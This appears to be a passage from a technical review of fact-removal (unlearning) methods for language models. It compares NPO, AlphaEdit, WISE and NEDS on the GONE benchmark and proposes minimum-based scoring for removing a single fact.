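In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) remove one Wikidata fact at a time, such as an award that Einstein won, and directly test whether the model can still correctly answer a question about an unrelated fact about him, such as his birthplace. Their benchmark also includes the question about the deleted fact in reverse, and questions that lead to the deleted answer through a chain of two or three facts.

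All scores in the table are percentages. The first three measure how much of the right answer's wording disappears from the response, and the last two measure how much remains. NEDS, the researchers' own method, combines NPO with training on ten related facts that the model should keep.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, target gone | Reverse question | Multi-step questions | Entity's other facts kept | Mistral 7B, other facts kept |
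|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 65.3 |
| NPO | 63.5 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 93.8 | 71.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 51.4 | 36.9 |
| WISE | 32.4 | 44.5 | 22.9 | 59.1 | 22.2 |
| NEDS | 100.0 | 72.5 | 100.0 | 69.8 | 83.9 |

AlphaEdit lowered the score for the entity's other facts by 29% in Llama and 43% in Mistral, and it removed the target fact less completely than NEDS did. Li and colleagues had found AlphaEdit one of the best methods for removal, but they tested it on other questions. This difference in results is expected from AlphaEdit's algebra.

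NEDS shows that a model can lose one fact about an entity and keep most of the unrelated ones, which is evidence against the idea that facts about an entity form an inseparable bundle. But the scores may not accurately measure what the model knows. NPO, a removal method, raised the score for facts to keep from 72.8 to 93.8, even though it has no way to teach the model these facts, so the score probably also depends on how the model phrases its answers. A garbled answer also counts as forgetting, because it contains none of the right words.

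To check what the model retains, the benchmark uses only facts more than three steps away from the deleted answer in the knowledge graph. This makes the test fair but excludes hard cases such as the sibling example, where an entity's other facts also imply the target.

### Scoring the removal of a single fact

A complete test of single-fact removal would combine three scores:

- **Target gone.** The test should ask for the fact in several wordings, in reverse, under aliases and as a multiple-choice question. The right comparison is a model that never learned the fact, which would still guess correctly now and then. For invented facts, researchers can train such a model.
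- **Supporting chains broken.** This is the share of chains, among those the model knew beforehand, that no longer imply the target. A chain should count only if at least one of its facts passes the same test as the target, with no partial credit.
- **Other attributes kept.** This is the share of unchanged answers about both people in the target fact, leaving out facts that someone deleted on purpose. It should require exact matches and count refusals as losses.

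Evaluations should report these scores alongside the number of extra facts deleted and the size of the smallest set that would have worked. They still need scores on other entities and general knowledge to detect wider damage.

Averaging the three scores would hide serious failures. Suppose that A and B have the same parents, and that the test covers equally many other facts about each of them. Four possible results would score as follows:

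| Result of the removal | Target gone | Chains broken | Other attributes kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Only the sibling fact goes | 100 | 0 | 100 | 67 |
| The model refuses every question about A | 100 | 100 | 50 | 83 |
| The sibling fact and A's parents go | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model that refuses to say anything about A would get an average of 83, even though it has lost all of A's other attributes. The lowest of the three scores is a better single measure than their average, and it would be 0, 0, 50 and 100 for these results.
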